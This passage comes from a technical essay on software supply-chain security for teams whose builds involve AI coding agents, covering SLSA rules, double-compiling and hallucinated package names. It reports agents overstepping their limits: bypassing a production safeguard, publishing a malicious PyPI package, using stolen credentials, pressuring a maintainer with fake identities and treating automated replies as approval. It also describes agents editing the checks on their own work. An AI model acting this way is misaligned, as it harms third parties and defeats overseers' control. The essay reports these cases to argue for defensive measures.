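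People don't make fully independent mistakes either. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Copies of one model share their training as well as the specification, so their mistakes could easily be more correlated than the students' were, though how much more would have to be measured. In the earlier calculation for independent rebuilders, this would raise q, the probability of a shared flaw, and adding more copies would not lower it.

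Sumner's reviewing agents started with a fresh context and saw the diff without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They caught errors, including code that would have freed the same memory twice. A fresh context keeps the reviewer from being swayed by the first agent's reasoning, but both agents still have the same gaps in their knowledge of Rust.

Diverse double-compiling may offer less protection if the same model wrote both the suspect compiler and the second compiler, T. If the compilers come from different companies, an attacker has to compromise both. If one model wrote both, tampering with its training once might be enough. This would still be difficult, because the model would have to put matching hidden code into two programs that it wrote on different occasions. The team can avoid this risk by choosing a T that the model didn't write.

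### Agents that can change the evidence

An agent with permission to edit the build system can affect the evidence about its own work at three points:

- The build script. If the script is in the repository, the agent's edit is part of C1. The provenance names C1, so a reviewer can find the edit, before or after the release.
- The checks. If the agent can edit the comparison script or the values that the deployment check expects, it can make them accept whatever it built. A passing check then tells the team very little.
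- The build platform. If the agent has an administrator's rights, it may be able to sign a false record. Even SLSA's Level 3 does not protect against this.

A rebuild by another organization still catches an agent that has tampered with the build machine or the platform. It doesn't catch a harmful command in the approved build script, because the rebuilder runs the same script.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran the model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard.

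That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. Bashi, a startup, was merging almost 129 changes a week. If each merge were one such task, the team would see a serious flag about every 12 weeks. The real rate could be higher or lower, because Bashi's tasks and permissions differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI also tested its own model, and acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it notices it is being evaluated.

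### Is an agent a second party?

SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so an agent can never be one of the two that Level 4 requires. But the number of humans who have to look at an agent's change still depends on whose account submits it:

| Who submits the change | Who approves it | Does it meet the two-person rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its own account | The engineer who directed it | No. Only one trusted person has agreed. |
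| The agent, from its own account | That engineer and a colleague | Yes |
| The agent, from the engineer's account | A colleague | Yes, if the engineer counts as the person who submitted it |
| The agent, from the engineer's account | A second agent | No |
| The agent, as a trusted robot with an exception | Nobody | The exception waives the rule |

An engineer and the agent they direct therefore count as one party at most. If the agent uses the engineer's account, the engineer may count as having agreed to a change they never read, and only the colleague has reviewed it. A team should give each agent its own account, even though this means more work for its reviewers. It should also prevent agents from approving anything through a person's account, as they did at Bashi.

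In Sumner's account of the Bun translation, one engineer directed the agents, reviewed the result and merged it. Two Claude instances had reviewed every line, but under SLSA's definitions this was still one party's decision.

#### Can an agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA requires that no single person can influence a trusted robot's identity or codebase, and it limits the robot to "explicitly defined contexts". Dependabot is one of its examples of a trusted robot.

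Whether an agent qualifies depends partly on what "codebase" includes. If it includes only the program that calls the model, a team could satisfy the definition by reviewing that program and pinning its version. But the vendor may update the model, an engineer may edit its instructions, and a stranger's bug report may steer it. On a reading that fits the rule's purpose, each of them, acting alone, can influence the agent.

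An agent with a very narrow job could reasonably qualify for an exception. For example, it might be allowed to change only the lock file, with a separate program that it can't edit accepting only new versions of packages the team already uses. The exception would then depend much more on that program than on the agent's judgment. An agent that can edit any file has no defined context in this sense and shouldn't get an exception.

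### Package names that models invent

A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers the name, the next team that follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models were invented. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts, so an attacker could predict some of them.

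These models are now several generations old, so the rates probably don't apply to the agents of late 2026. Today's agents can also try to install a package and see an error if it doesn't exist. But in the most important case, where an attacker has registered the name, they see no error.

A lock file doesn't help when a package is new, because it records the digest of whatever the registry supplied. The invoice team could restrict its build to packages on a list that a person maintains. The agent can ask for an addition, and the person checks who publishes the package, how old it is and whether the team needs it.

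### Agents and supply-chain attacks in 2026

In 2026, during a security test, the model Mythos 5 created a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incident as part of a review of 141,006 test runs. The test included a fictional company whose instructions named a package that did not exist, and Mythos 5 used that name. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

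Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was part of the simulation. Anthropic considers the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, but says the model went further than it should have, regardless of what it believed.

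The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July. It ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI as attributing 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

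According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, all the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and it is unclear how far the model recognized it was dealing with real people. OpenAI adds that AISI gave the agents internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it.

AISI then deliberately tested for this behavior in a simulation that could not affect real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the September results for three OpenAI models, none of which had been asked to carry out a supply-chain attack.

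| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before its release | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

AISI had switched off the Astra filters that normally block such activity, so the figure doesn't show how often the released product would do this. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. But it still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems.

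Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A system that lets agents request approval therefore has to require a clear yes from an identified person for one particular action, and treat every other answer as a no.

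OpenAI's simulation, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, used everyday coding tasks. AISI used security tests in which an attack was a tempting way to reach the goal. A model can improve on everyday tasks and get worse on security tests, so AISI's results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's.

None of these cases was a trusting-trust attack on a real build tool. The maintainer stopped AISI's agent, the September attacks were simulated, and Anthropic describes a package that stole credentials rather than one that copied itself into compilers. The cases do show that some models will try to put malicious code into other people's software without being asked. Writing the self-copying part may not be the main obstacle, since Thompson's version took 99 lines of C and a short script. An agent would still have to get a compromised binary to the people who build with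 it.

### Keeping the checks away from the agent

The invoice team should keep the agent from changing the programs that check its work. The team can move the release workflow, the comparison script and the expected values to a second repository, which the agent can read but not edit. The production server's policy should go there too. The agent can still suggest improvements, but a person has to make them.

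Access settings may not be enough if the agent can break into the build system. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no people were defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the models could do the same to a real company. The result is still a good reason to put the build platform on a separate network, with administrators' passwords that have never been stored on an agent's machine.

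Some build files, such as the lock file, the build script and `.gitattributes`, have to stay in the service's own repository. The team can require a second approval from someone who knows the build system for any change to these files, and GitHub can enforce this automatically. The extra work should be manageable, because most changes to the invoice service don't affect the build. The team can submit those that do separately, so that reviewers don't overlook a three-line change to the build script among 2,000 lines of other code. The approver should confirm by pressing a physical security key, which an agent can't do.

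SLSA's source track also lets an organization add its own statements to the signed summary for each revision. The invoice team could add a statement that a second person approved every change to the build files, and its production server could refuse images whose source revision lacks that statement.

#### Recording which model did the work

The TODO Group, an association of offices that manage companies' use of open-source software, describes an experimental program called OpenFab that records how an agent made a change. OpenFab turns a request into a specification with conditions that a computer can check, has an agent write the code, and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs a record of the model, its instructions and the approvals. A team can require approval from several people, and the agent can't merge its own work.

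Such a record is useful only if its conditions are correct. If the same agent turns the request into conditions and then writes the code, it can make the per-address mistake in both, and OpenFab will sign an accurate record of a faulty change. People should approve the conditions before the agent writes any code.

The record can also help the team choose an independent check, which may be its more valuable use. The team can look up which model wrote a tool and pick a check with a different origin. For a compiler written by Claude, the team could run tests from another company's model, compare the compiler with GCC, and rebuild it on a system whose basic tools predate both models.

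### Cheaper proofs, rebuilds and small compilers

Agents could also make binding much easier. Many of the best safeguards are rare because they take too much skilled work, some of which agents can now do cheaply. The Bun translation cost about 16 cents a line. Paying an engineer $100 an hour just to read code, at 200 lines an hour, costs 50 cents a line.

The case for agents is strongest where the work is hard to do but easy to check. An agent could search for the stray date or path in each of the 512 Debian source packages that did not match their rebuilds in May 2026, and propose a correction. Another rebuild would show whether the results now match, so nobody would have to trust the agent's explanation. A person would still have to read the correction, but it would often be only a few lines long.

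Proofs have the same advantage. An agent may need thousands of steps to prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of its source, but a small program can check every step. If the checker is sound, the agent's motives and mistakes matter only in the statement it proves. For example, "the service counts every request" is easier to prove than "no customer can make more than 100 requests a minute", and a hurried reviewer might accept the first in place of the second. The team therefore has to write the statement itself or read it very carefully.

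Agents could also write compilers for diverse double-compiling. Few companies would have paid for the secret compiler that Wheeler suggested in 2009, but the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote cost less than $20,000. Since Go 1.4 is written in C, a compiler like Carlini's might serve as a third starting point for Ayer's check of the Go toolchain, alongside GCC and Clang.

The history of Carlini's compiler would not be completely separate from that of existing compilers. It is written in Rust, so the Rust compiler has to build it, and the Rust compiler normally uses LLVM, as Clang does. It would also need an outside assembler and linker until its own work reliably. Still, an attacker who had compromised GCC years earlier could not have known about Carlini's compiler.

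A small compiler is better for this purpose than a powerful one. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 500 hours to read Carlini's 100,000-line compiler, but only 25 hours to read one of 5,000 lines. The team could ask an agent to write the shortest compiler that can build the one program the team wants to test, with no regard for speed or for C features the program doesn't use. Two engineers could then each read the whole compiler within a week before approving it.
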